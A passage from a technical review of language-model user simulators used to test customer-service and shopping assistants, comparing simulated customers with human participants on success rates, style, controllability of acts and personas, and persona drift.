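The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with the American participants and averaged 50% with simulated customers, the latter because of how the researchers had chosen the tasks. The averages are close, but the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, its success rate with people was 39.0%.

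Some of this error would appear even with a perfect simulator. A task on which the agent succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing in all five trial runs, and people would seem to do surprisingly well on it. If tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, tasks with no successes in five runs would have an average true rate of 14%, and those with five successes would average 86%. Chance alone would produce an average error of about 8.6 points across all six levels. Chance can't easily explain the result at the 60% level, where the expected true rate would be 57%. Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this problem by basing difficulty on all 31 simulators.

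Chance in the trial runs also can't explain differences between the groups, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results.

| Group | Agent's success with people (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
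| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The simulated average of 50% is close to the success rate for speakers of Standard American English, but more than ten points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A team that checked its simulator only against the first group would think it accurate. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap between the two dialect groups grew to 19 points, although this age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

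The difference between the dialect groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, but its cause is less clear. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version. Dialect may not be the reason, because the two groups also differed in race, and people who speak a dialect at home don't necessarily use it when they write to a shop. The differences between countries were too small to rule out chance.

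Changing the simulator's model also changed the agent's score. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The newer model may play the customer better, or it may have seen the tasks in its training data. Either way, a company that updated its simulator and its agent together could mistake the difference for an improvement in the agent.

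Seshadri and colleagues also tried to correct the simulator with small changes to the prompt. An instruction to limit polite phrases reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 6.2 points for Indian participants, but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical local name and a city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 points for Kenya. With so few tasks, some of these differences in error are probably due to chance. Still, nobody could have told from the simulated conversations alone which prompt change would help which group. In Zhou and colleagues' study, a prompt designed to make GPT-5-mini more human lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

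### Were the participants realistic customers?

The people in both studies were also playing a role. They had no shoes to return and no money at stake, so they may have been less persistent, less angry or less careful than real customers. This weakens any claim that the human results show how an agent performs in daily use.

Comparing simulators with participants who play customers from written instructions may exaggerate how much easier simulators are for the agent. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to find out who had caused each failure. They blamed the customer alone in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones, and the agent alone in 24.5% and 48.9%. Real customers would also make some of the human errors, such as misunderstanding the agent's question. Other errors may come from misreading the written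 instructions. A real customer who wants a refund doesn't need to look up what they want, so the agent might do better with real customers than with participants playing them.

Zhou and colleagues also removed participants who played their roles badly. GPT-5 rated each conversation and survey, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 80 out of 100. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had approved. The filter makes sense because some paid participants click through a study without reading, but it may also remove people who are careless in the way real customers are. That would make the remaining participants more like the simulators.

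The true difference in success rates could therefore be larger or smaller than 14 points. Role-playing is a less likely explanation for the differences in style, because someone playing a customer has little reason to write shorter and ruder messages than they would as a real one. Both studies found that simulated customers used polite phrases much more often than people did. The studies agree less about message length. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's messages averaged 13.4 words, close to the human averages.

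### What the index leaves out

The behaviour scores depend on searches for particular words and patterns. The program counts "instead" as a sign that the customer has changed plans, even if a shoe customer who writes "I'd like a refund instead of an exchange" had planned that from the start. Zhou and colleagues searched every message, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake, so they acknowledge that the fourth score measures how common such language is and doesn't show that an error caused it.

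The Dice formula also gives a lot of weight to rare behaviours. A simulator that does something in 2% of messages when people do it in 1% scores 66.7. It would get the same score for 60% against 30%, though that difference affects far more messages. Average message length also counts towards both the style and information scores.

Style accounts for about two fifths of the distance between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people. The style score partly measures how often the customer uses long dashes, which probably doesn't affect whether an airline agent finds the right reservation. Zhou and colleagues checked the style result with a separate program that rates formality. It classified 70% of one simulator's messages as formal, compared with 52% of people's. This confirms the direction of the difference, but the gap appears smaller than in the style scores.

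The human score for ratings, 97.4, is surprisingly high. If it means that two people who did the same task differed by an average of only 2.6% of the scale, it is hard to reconcile with Dou and colleagues' finding that most pairs of people disagreed. Leaving ratings out changes little, though, as DeepSeek-V3.1 would then score 76.4 and people 91.7.

A more serious problem for testers is that the index is a poor guide to which simulator best predicts an agent's success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3, yet its calibration error of 0.081 equalled the error between groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index but a larger error, 0.119. Across all 31 simulators, the correlation between the average behaviour score and the calibration error is about −0.15. Many of the differences in calibration are small enough to be due to chance, but anyone who wants to predict an agent's success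 rate should look at calibration directly. Zhou and colleagues call the index a summary and recommend reporting behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately.

### The fine-tuned models had learned from other conversations

Supporters of fine-tuning can object that none of the specialised models had been trained on customer service. UserLM-8b was trained on general conversations with chatbots. The tested version of HumanLM was trained on 46,000 responses by 4,600 Reddit users, according to the model description on FriendliAI, a service that hosts AI models. Wu and colleagues' larger collection for HumanLM includes sources such as blog comments and book reviews, which don't require people to supply details such as order numbers. CoSER-8B, which scored best of the four with an index of 67.2, was trained to play characters from literature.

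This objection is sound as far as the method is concerned. The results don't show how well a simulator would do if it were trained on a company's own support chats, like the simulator Veyret and colleagues built from a telecommunications company's records. Zhou and colleagues agree that this remains untested. They did not train a model on their 451 participants' conversations because they needed them for the evaluation.

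The results are still a warning for developers who want to download a ready-made simulator. UserLM-8b had done better than GPT-4o on nearly every test of realism by Naous and colleagues, but in customer service its index was nine points lower, and only its reactions to errors were closer to people's. Its earlier results did not indicate how it would behave with a detailed customer instruction. A developer could have learned this only by comparing it with people on that kind of task.

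### Repeating part of the test with people

Zhou and colleagues want developers to keep using simulators, which they consider valuable for fast, repeatable experiments. They propose that developers compare assistants on the full set of tasks with simulated users, then have people do a smaller set that covers every domain and includes both easier and harder tasks. Developers would then report whether the ranking of the assistants and the main conclusions stay the same with people.

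They add that developers who use human conversations to improve a simulator should evaluate it on a separate set. Otherwise the simulator may match only the people it was adjusted to. A comparison in one setting doesn't carry over to another, so a shop can't rely on results from airline customers. Seshadri and colleagues recommend comparing the simulator with people from different demographic groups and running the test with several simulators.

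The number of people a team needs depends on what it wants to find out. Suppose the simulator predicts a success rate of 77.8% and the true rate is 63.6%. A hundred conversations with people would estimate the true rate with a standard error of 4.8 percentage points, which would usually be enough to reveal the 14.2-point gap. At the $11 per conversation that Dou and colleagues spent, this would cost about $1,100. Shorter conversations might cost less, since theirs took more than 20 minutes and Seshadri and colleagues allowed only about ten minutes per task.

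Confirming a close ranking is much more expensive. If one version of the assistant succeeds with 63.6% of customers and another with 68.6%, the shop would need about 1,400 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would cost about $31,000 at the same price. A small human test can show that a simulator is badly wrong about an assistant, but it usually can't show which of two similar assistants is better.

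## Whether a simulator stays realistic outside the data it learned from

In open chat, fine-tuned simulators look far more human than prompted ones, but in customer service, most of the fine-tuned simulators that researchers have compared with people looked less human than prompted ones. Two comparisons show this clearly by using the same small model with and without extra training. When Gul and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B to play a user, 2.6% of its conversations passed for real, and after fine-tuning on WildChat, 68.2% did. In customer service, Zhou and colleagues measured a User-Sim Index of 69.5 for a prompted Qwen2.5-7B and 59.8 for HumanLike-7B, a version of that model trained to sound more human.

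This matters because developers run tests to try out changes that their records don't cover. The shop's recorded customers were all writing to its old assistant, so the records don't show how customers would react if the new assistant asked for a photo of the shoes or misunderstood more requests. The simulator has to generalise, and it may become less realistic the more the assistant changes.

### Shopping with a good and a bad assistant

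*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that Google researchers built to test whether a simulator stays realistic outside the data it learned from. It contains 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants looked for clothes or shoes with an AI assistant. Participants received four tasks and shopped as if for themselves. The assistant answered each message with a short text and up to 12 products.

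A program randomly sent about 80% of the tasks to a good assistant and the rest to a deliberately bad one. Participants knew that they were using an experimental prototype, but not that there were two versions. The bad assistant had a worse product search and was instructed to misread keywords slightly, dwell on the least important requirement and insert fun facts. In a later conversation with a simulated customer who wanted comfortable everyday sneakers, it asked about the customer's experience with a kind of foam sole and offered some history of the sneaker.

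After each task, participants went back through the conversation and marked how they had felt at each turn. They reported frustration at a rate of 6% with the good assistant and 16% with the bad one, which still did not frustrate most people. Satisfaction fell from 38% with the good assistant to 23% with the bad one. Participants also accepted fewer recommendations from the bad assistant, though that difference could be due to chance.

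### Retrieved examples as a middle way

Meshi and colleagues compared three simulators built on Google's Gemini models. One was a prompted model, told that a lack of progress would worsen the customer's mood and that an annoyed customer could leave. Another was Gemini 2.5 Flash fine-tuned on the participants' messages.

The remaining simulator used retrieved examples, a method that falls between prompting and fine-tuning. Before each message, a program searches the records for the three conversations most similar to the current one and adds them to the prompt. The model can then imitate real customers in a similar situation without changing its weights. A developer can add new records without retraining the model, but still needs records to begin with, and every message requires a search and a longer prompt.

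### Counterfactual validation

The researchers' main test, counterfactual validation, checks how a simulator reacts to an assistant that behaves differently from the one in its data. It has three steps:

1. Train the simulator, or fill its store of examples, using only conversations with the good assistant.
2. Have the simulator talk to the bad assistant.
3. Compare the results with people's conversations with the bad assistant.

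The random assignment makes the last step fair. If patient people had been more likely to choose the bad assistant, a simulator that learned from the other customers would look too impatient even if it had learned their behavior perfectly.

For each of 11 measures, such as the number of turns, the researchers calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max |F_sim(x) − F_people(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of conversations with a value of x or less, and D is the largest gap between the two groups' shares. If 60% of people finish within three turns but only 10% of simulated customers do, D is at least 0.5. Two random groups of people who used the good assistant differed by less than 0.1 on every measure.

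The table shows D for six of the measures with the bad assistant. Lower values are closer to people.

| Measure | Prompted | Retrieved examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| Words written by the user | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 |
| Stating preferences | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
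| Negative feedback | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.022 |

The fine-tuned simulator was closer to people than the prompted one on nine of the 11 measures, and the simulator given retrieved examples was closer on ten. Meshi and colleagues write that retrieved examples generalised better than fine-tuning, but in their results fine-tuning did better on eight measures. The fine-tuned simulator's conversations still differed greatly in length from people's.

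In a blog post also titled *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) write that the prompted simulator remained "unnaturally polite and patient" with the bad assistant, despite its instructions about mood. The other two simulators showed more frustration, as people had. This is weaker evidence than the figures in the table, because a language model estimated the frustration from the transcripts. In real conversations, its estimates correlated with participants' own reports at only 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement. Outside human raters did no better, at 0.12. The model also overestimated how much more satisfying the good assistant was.

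The researchers also tried the reverse, giving the simulator examples of conversations with the bad assistant and testing it with the good one. Retrieved examples beat prompting on nine of 11 measures. There were too few conversations with the bad assistant to fine-tune a model on them.

One comparison suggests that the test was fairly easy. Meshi and colleagues also fine-tuned a simulator on conversations with both assistants. With the bad assistant, this simulator matched people less closely on eight measures than the simulator trained only on conversations with the good assistant, and more closely on one. Perhaps people behaved so similarly with the two assistants that the extra conversations added little useful training data, or perhaps the two training runs differed by chance. Either way, the results don't show how realistic a simulator would be with an assistant that provokes very different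 behaviour.

### Closer to people but still easy to detect

Meshi and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell real conversations from simulated ones, and it classified 99% of new conversations correctly. On average, it gave simulated conversations a 0.4% probability of being real, and its results were almost the same for all three simulators. Even a simple program that looked only at words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time.

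The simulators did not all have the same faults. A discriminator trained to recognise the prompted simulator caught only 4% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations, but one trained to recognise the fine-tuned simulator caught 96% of the prompted simulator's. Fine-tuning had apparently removed the most obvious signs of a simulated customer and left subtler ones that a discriminator could still learn.

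Fine-tuning had brought several kinds of behaviour much closer to people's, but a developer who looked only at the detection scores would conclude that it had achieved nothing.

### When a simulator learns the old assistant's habits

A later Google study, *Controllable User Simulation*, added more shoe-shopping assistants with different styles. The researchers trained simulators on people's conversations with nine of them and kept four for testing, including a long-winded "Domain Expert" and a very terse "Efficient Matchmaker".

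In the standard method, a language model writes a description of each complete recorded conversation, and the simulator learns to produce the user's messages from that description. The researchers compared this with a simulator that uses only the conversation so far to estimate the user's current state, such as mood or confusion, before each message. A further version also received the assistant's instructions. The table gives the average number of words per user message.

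| New assistant | People | Whole-conversation description | Turn-by-turn state | Turn-by-turn state and assistant's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain Expert | 12.0 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Empathetic Listener | 11.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| Efficient Matchmaker | 11.7 | 25.4 | 14.1 | 11.8 |
| Enthusiastic Rambler | 12.4 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.5 |

People wrote messages of about the same length to all four assistants. The standard simulator wrote nearly three times as much to the Matchmaker as to the Rambler. It also expressed negative feelings in 27% of conversations with the Matchmaker, compared with 12% for people.

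A description of the whole conversation partly records what the old assistant did. Suppose customers buy one pair of shoes 80% of the time when an assistant recommends it, and another pair 20% of the time. If the old assistant recommended each equally often, half the recorded conversations end in a purchase. A new assistant that always recommends the better pair should sell it to 80% of customers. But if the shop samples descriptions from the old records, half of them will still include a purchase, and the simulated success rate will stay at 50%.

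These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because the fine-tuned simulator in the ConvApparel study received only the conversation so far, with no such description. The repaired simulators are also promising, but they were tested with models trained to imitate the original assistants, so their close match with people still needs to be tested with the originals.

### Possible causes of the conflict

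ConvApparel changed the assistant but kept the task the same. Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM-8b with a new assistant, a new kind of task and much more detailed instructions all at once, so its poor result has several possible explanations.

Model size is the easiest to rule out as the main cause. The prompted Qwen2.5-7B is slightly smaller than UserLM-8b but scored well above it in customer service, 69.5 to 62.0. Veyret and colleagues fine-tuned models with at most a billion weights on telecommunications support chats, and a version of Qwen did best with both human judges and discriminators. The discriminators easily recognised conversations involving the much larger GPT-4o-mini.

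That result points to the training domain instead, since these models had learned from customer-service conversations. *TRACER* (2026) gives similar evidence for a simulator trained on customer-service dialogue. Judges often called customers played by Gemini and Doubao models non-human because they gave too much information at once, noting this fault at rates of 78% to 87%. The trained simulator gave information more gradually, as real customers do.

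But a simulator can do fairly well in customer service without training on it. *OdysSim* (2026) introduces OSIM, a model trained to simulate human behaviour more generally. On Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, which were unlike its training data, OSIM came close to DeepSeek-V3.1, the best prompted simulator. DeepSeek's small lead came from its survey answers and its predictions of the agent's success, while OSIM's messages were at least as humanlike. DeepSeek's advantage still matters for a shop that wants to predict success rates.

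Long instructions are another plausible cause. Customers in τ-bench must keep track of order numbers, conditions and second choices, whereas ConvApparel's customers could choose any shoes they liked. UserLM-8b sometimes confused the roles and opened with "Hi, I'm a customer service agent", which fits Zhou and colleagues' view that the specialised models struggle with complicated instructions.

Gul and colleagues found that complicated tasks make simulators less natural, even in open chat. As the number of requirements rose from one to seven, the share of conversations that passed for real fell from 76% to 29% for UserLM-8b, from 96% to 38% for their own fine-tuned model, and from 36% to 3% for the prompted GPT-5.6-Sol. Complexity alone therefore did not make prompting better than fine-tuning. The simulators received only a short summary of each task, so the experiment did not test long instructions.

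Two of the three detectors used by Gul and colleagues learned what real users sound like from WildChat, the same collection used to fine-tune the model. This could favour the fine-tuned model, but it doesn't explain the whole advantage, because Pangram, which wasn't built for WildChat, classified 51% of the fine-tuned Llama's text as human-written, compared with 3% of the prompted version's.

The User-Sim Index gives style much less weight, but that can't fully explain the customer-service results either. HumanLike-7B scored 35.7 for style and the prompted Qwen scored 35.2, so HumanLike-7B's training brought no clear gain even in style. It scored 16 points lower for how customers share information and 24 points lower for how they ask for clarification.

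The table shows what each comparison held constant.

| Study | Same underlying model? | Fine-tuned on this kind of conversation? | Instructions for the user | Closer to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gul and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Short summary | Fine-tuned |
| Meshi and colleagues | Same family | Yes | Almost none | Fine-tuned, on most measures |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen and HumanLike | Yes | No | Long and detailed | Prompted |
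| *OdysSim* | No | No | Long and detailed | Nearly equal |

In the two studies that favour fine-tuning, the model had learned from the kind of conversation it was tested on and had few instructions to follow. Both conditions were different in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, so it can't separate the effect of unfamiliar conversations from the effect of more instructions. OSIM's result suggests that unfamiliar conversations alone don't necessarily make a trained simulator unrealistic. The most likely explanation is that narrow fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to follow instructions, and that this matters most when the instructions are long and unlike those in its training. But OSIM differs from the other models in too many ways for its result to confirm this.

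### An experiment that would settle it

The decisive experiment would compare two versions of the same model, one prompted and one fine-tuned on customer-service conversations. Both versions and a new group of human participants would play the same customers with the same assistant. The researchers would then compare the simulators' behaviour and success rates with the participants'.

Each simulator should do every task twice, once with the full instructions and once with a short version that keeps only the facts the assistant needs, to separate the possible causes. If the fine-tuned simulator behaves more like people than the prompted one in both cases, the earlier models probably failed because they were trained on the wrong conversations. If it does so only with the short version, long instructions are the problem. If the prompted simulator is closer to people in both cases, fine-tuning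 isn't worthwhile for this model even with suitable records. The test should also include at least one assistant that is absent from the training records, to check whether the result holds when the assistant changes.

Support logs used for training don't come with instructions for the customer, so someone has to reconstruct them. The instructions should contain only what the customer knew and wanted at the start, because describing how the conversation went would bring back the problem that the later Google study found.

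New participants are necessary because developers already judge their simulators against the existing human conversations, so the simulators may end up fitted to those participants. *CUEing User Simulators*, for example, uses 483 conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study. If three people did each of τ-bench's 165 tasks with each of two assistants, the resulting 990 conversations would cost about $11,000, at the $11 per conversation that Dou and colleagues spent.

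## Whether a tester can set one attribute and leave the rest unchanged

The shop's test of impatient customers works only if the tester can change the simulated customer's patience and nothing else.

Patience is part of the persona. Testers may also want to control the task, such as getting a refund on order 48213, and the purpose of a single message, such as correcting a mistake.

A model can handle one of these three well and another badly. UserLM-8b kept to its original request 94.7% of the time when the assistant suggested another subject, but it left out about half the requirements of the longest tasks. When Wang and colleagues told it which act to perform, it performed that act in only 44.9% of cases.

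### Training a simulator to perform a requested act

That figure comes from *Intent Speaks Louder*, which introduces a simulator called UserIDA. Before each message, UserIDA receives one of six instructions, called directives, about the act. The examples here are invented.

| Directive | What the message does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initiate | Opens a new request | "do you sell boots too" |
| Amend | Changes or extends the current request | "can you refund my other card" |
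| Supply | Gives information | "48213" |
| Repair | Says the assistant got something wrong | "thats not my order" |
| Set register | Tells the assistant how to behave | "short answers please" |
| Ground/accept | Accepts, thanks, continues or closes | "ok thanks" |

The training data came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with language models. Qwen3.5-9B labelled the act in each user message, and the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter base Llama model on 444,635 of these messages. For each one, the model received the conversation so far, a profile of the user and the directive, and learned to produce the user's message.

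The fine-tuned model still sometimes wrote a good message that performed the wrong act, so reinforcement learning followed. The model writes four candidate replies, and each receives a quality score q, which mostly measures how close it is in meaning to the real user's message. Qwen3.5-9B checks which replies perform the requested act. If some do and some don't, the program calculates

Δ = max(0, highest q among wrong-act replies − lowest q among right-act replies + 0.10)

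and subtracts Δ from the score of every wrong-act reply. The best wrong-act reply then scores at least 0.10 less than the worst right-act reply.

In an invented example, the assistant has opened the wrong order, the directive is Repair, and the real customer wrote "no, refund the other order". In the group of replies being scored, the one that accepts the wrong order gets the highest quality score because it shares so many words with the real message.

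| Reply | Right act? | Quality | Training weight without the shift | Reward after the shift | Training weight after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "thats not my order" | Yes | 0.30 | +0.26 | 0.30 | +1.09 |
| "wrong" | Yes | 0.22 | −0.65 | 0.22 | +0.57 |
| "yes, refund that order" | No | 0.41 | +1.51 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| "do you sell boots too" | No | 0.18 | −1.11 | −0.11 | −1.58 |

Here Δ is 0.41 − 0.22 + 0.10 = 0.29. Without the shift, training would favour the customer who accepts the mistake. A fixed bonus for the right act could also fail, because with a bonus of 0.10, "thats not my order" would score 0.40, just below 0.41.

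The shift can't help when all four replies perform the wrong act, because there is no better reply to prefer. The model must already follow directives fairly well before this stage begins.

Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with only the quality score, which rewards resemblance to real users. The messages became more similar to real ones, but the simulator became slightly harder to control, with the share of messages that performed the requested act falling from 82.0% to 80.7%. With the shift added, that share rose to 86.6%, and the messages kept most of the gain in similarity.

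### How reliably simulators follow directives

In the main test, the simulators continued real conversations, and the directive was to perform the act the real user had performed next. A second test varied only the directive. Human annotators helped select 48 points in conversations where all six acts would make sense, and each simulator wrote six messages at every point, one per directive. The table gives the percentage of messages that performed the requested act.

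| Simulator | Main test, no directive | Main test, with directive | Only the directive changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8b | 36.7 | 44.9 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, base model | 40.3 | 56.2 | 41.3 |
| USP, a fine-tuned simulator | 56.3 | 62.3 | 22.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 50.7 | 76.0 | – |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 51.2 | 77.3 | – |
| UserIDA before RL | – | 82.0 | 66.3 |
| UserIDA | – | 86.6 | 75.4 |

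The main test makes a tester's control over the simulator look better than it is. About 41% of the test's messages open a new request, so a simulator that always opened a new request would score about 41%, only four points less than UserLM-8b. In the second test, UserLM-8b and USP did little better than the 17% that a simulator would score by ignoring the directive and always performing the same act.

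At one of the 48 points, the assistant had just outlined a story about a teenager with elemental powers. UserIDA wrote "this doesn't really fit my description, please try again" when the directive was Repair and "continue" when the directive was to accept. USP wrote "Please expand on Act I" for three different directives.

In the second test, the base model followed directives twice as often as UserLM-8b, with the same kind of instructions and examples. Training UserLM-8b only to imitate users may have made it less responsive to other instructions, which would fit its poor results in customer service.

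The second test left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the strongest prompted models in the main test. GPT-4o's score rose by 26 points when it received the directive, so prompting gives some control over the act. The study doesn't show how much of UserIDA's advantage would remain if GPT-4o also had to perform six different acts at the same point.

Another weakness is that Qwen3.5-9B labelled the training data, determined the rewards and graded the results. UserIDA had therefore learned how this grader distinguishes, for example, a new request from a change to the current one. Experts independently labelled some of the generated messages and judged that 90.8% of UserIDA's performed the right act, compared with 49.2% of USP's, which confirms UserIDA's lead over USP. They did not label GPT-4o's messages, so part of UserIDA's nine-point lead over GPT-4o may come from training on the grader's own labels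 and rewards.

Control also weakened when the simulator had to continue from its own earlier messages. In a small trial with 24 scenarios, UserIDA performed the requested act only 51.2% of the time. A tester who needs the simulated customer to object at a particular moment should have a program check that message and request another if it contains no objection.

These tests measure only whether the requested act occurs. Controllability also requires the customer's tone, knowledge and patience to stay the same when the act changes.

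### A persona prompt with unwanted effects

Persona settings are harder to check than directives because a trait such as patience can affect every message. Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic customer with a prompt based on the differences they had found between simulators and people. The prompt included instructions to release information bit by bit, vary its tone, sound unsure at times, ask what the agent means, object to bad answers and show annoyance at mistakes. The model played the same 50 τ-bench customers with this prompt and with the standard one.

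| Measure (%) | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| Clarifying questions | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Emotional messages | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Messages that change plan | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

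Politeness and pacing became more humanlike, but expressions of uncertainty went from near the human rate to twice that rate. Emotional messages became rarer even though the model was prompted to show frustration. Em dashes became more common, although nobody had asked for them.

Overall, the User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The score for reactions to errors accounts for 3.9 of the 6.3 points lost and depends partly on behaviour that occurs in about 1% of messages. But the calibration error also rose, from 0.18 to 0.29, so the simulator became a worse guide to the agent's success with people. The trial used one model and one prompt that changed several things at once, so it can't show which instruction had which effect. Zhou and colleagues don't conclude that prompting must fail.

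### Why changing one trait also changes others

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed one trait at a time. They described a person who either liked or disliked risk, then asked the model whether that person would use a vivid tangerine phone case or a muted pewter one. If the risk-lover chooses tangerine 70% of the time and the cautious person 40%, the shift is 0.30. They counted any shift above 0.15 as a failure.

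The prompt either omitted the person's colour preference, stated a definite one, or said that the person had no consistent preference. Five openly available models were each tested on 477 cases covering two pairs of traits. At most 3.6% of cases failed when the prompt stated a definite preference, compared with 37.7% to 76.3%, depending on the model, when it said the person had no consistent preference. The models often correctly reported that the person had no preference, but the person's attitude to risk still affected the choice.

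This can distort the result a tester cares about. In another experiment, the simulated person chose between a volatile fund and a stable one. The prompt stated that the brochures' colours were random and that the person had no colour preference. When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, risk-loving simulated people chose it 95 percentage points more often than cautious ones. When the colours were swapped, the difference was 69.5 points. Three of the five models showed this effect, and the other two showed little or none.

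The researchers traced the problem to the point where the model draws on the description of the person's attitude to risk while comparing the options. Blocking that connection reduced the unwanted shifts by 72% to 88%, but also removed nearly all of the intended effect on risky choices.

Instructions to keep unrelated preferences fixed did not reliably help either. With long life stories, 41% to 71% of cases still shifted. The Berkeley dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models* recommends combining such stories with base models to make personas more realistic and consistent. But the stories may be poorly suited to isolating one trait, since each story ties many traits together.

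Testers should state a definite value for any attribute they want to keep fixed. The shop should write that the customer wants the refund on the original card, rather than that the customer doesn't mind where it goes. But stating a value can weaken another setting, as in one model where a stated preference for muted colours reduced the effect of the risk setting by 18%.

These experiments used choices between two options, mostly outside conversation, and had no human participants. People who like risk may also prefer brighter phone cases, in which case the shift would be realistic, even though the tester had asked the model to prevent it.

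The shop therefore has to decide what it wants to measure. If it wants to know how often its assistant fails with real impatient customers, it should make the simulated ones vaguer too, provided that real impatient customers are vaguer. Records of those customers are the best way to check this. If it wants to know the effect of impatience alone, it must keep vagueness fixed, and the result won't predict that failure rate.

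### Pretending not to know

A tester may also need a user who lacks knowledge, such as a beginner or a child. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compared six models, prompted to act as fifth-graders, with real students. The students answered 69% of the questions correctly and the models 96% to 99%. GPT-5.4 was further from the students than GPT-4o-mini was. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls this problem "competence leakage" and points out that a factually correct message can still be wrong for the learner it is supposed to represent.

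Such errors are easy to find when questions have right answers, but harder in opinions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, paired obscure real products and organisations with invented ones that had similar names, such as "Psyllium husk" and "Psyllyer humb". They told the simulated person that he or she had never heard of the item, then asked for a rating from 1 to 7. A model that could ignore what it knew should have given the real and invented items about the same ratings.

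When asked directly, the simulated person never claimed to know the real item. Yet real items with a good reputation scored 0.32 points higher than their invented twins, and all five models showed the effect. For items with a bad reputation, the average difference was close to zero because opposite errors cancelled out. Harmful household chemicals scored 0.57 points lower than their twins, while brands with a bad record scored 0.63 points higher.

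The effect is small, and the product names may explain part of it. A person who has never heard of either product might also prefer the one that sounds real, and the study had no human ratings for comparison. The study does show that a tester can't check a persona's ignorance just by asking about it. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the same problem could make simulated customers unnaturally cooperative if they know something about the solution that a real customer wouldn't.

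### Group labels that exaggerate or erase differences

Testers sometimes describe a persona by age, nationality, politics or profession and leave the model to infer the behaviour. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested this with two large surveys, one from the United States and one covering 63 countries. Four models received the demographic details of real respondents and answered as those people. The researchers then calculated how much a group label explains:

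η² = variation between groups / total variation

The value is 0 if the label says nothing about a person's answer and 1 if it determines the answer completely.

In the American survey, political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models. The models also made the gaps between groups two to four times too large, and more capable models were no better.

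Other evidence suggests the opposite. Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-written article, reports a study by the Nielsen Norman Group, a usability research firm. The firm asked 604 professionals and 120 simulated ones a question about terminology. Terms containing "UX" were used by 44% of real product managers and 93% of simulated ones. Across all professions, the figures were about 70% and 84%, so the simulation largely failed to reproduce what set product managers apart.

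Models may exaggerate some differences between groups and erase others because they give each group's most common answer too often. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another agree with a statement. If a model always gives the majority answer, these figures become 0% and 100%, and η² rises from 0.04 to 1. If the true figures are 60% and 80%, both become 100% and the difference disappears. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Chen and colleagues' study also exaggerated differences when they gave a probability for every possible answer.

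These errors were measured in survey answers, and their size may differ in conversations with an assistant. Still, a tester who wants short messages or missing information should ask for those directly, because a group label may produce too much of the behaviour, too little of it, or several other changes at once.

### Persona drift

A persona can also fade during a conversation, which researchers call persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant drift within eight rounds. One proposed explanation is that the original instructions lose influence as the conversation gets longer.

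Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, measured whether each message fits the persona, whether messages fit one another, and whether the simulated user answers questions consistently. Training with these measures as rewards reduced inconsistency by more than 55% for simulated patients, students and chat partners. *SPASM* (2026) asks the simulated user the same questions about concerns, emotions and motivation before and during the conversation, and measures how much the answers change.

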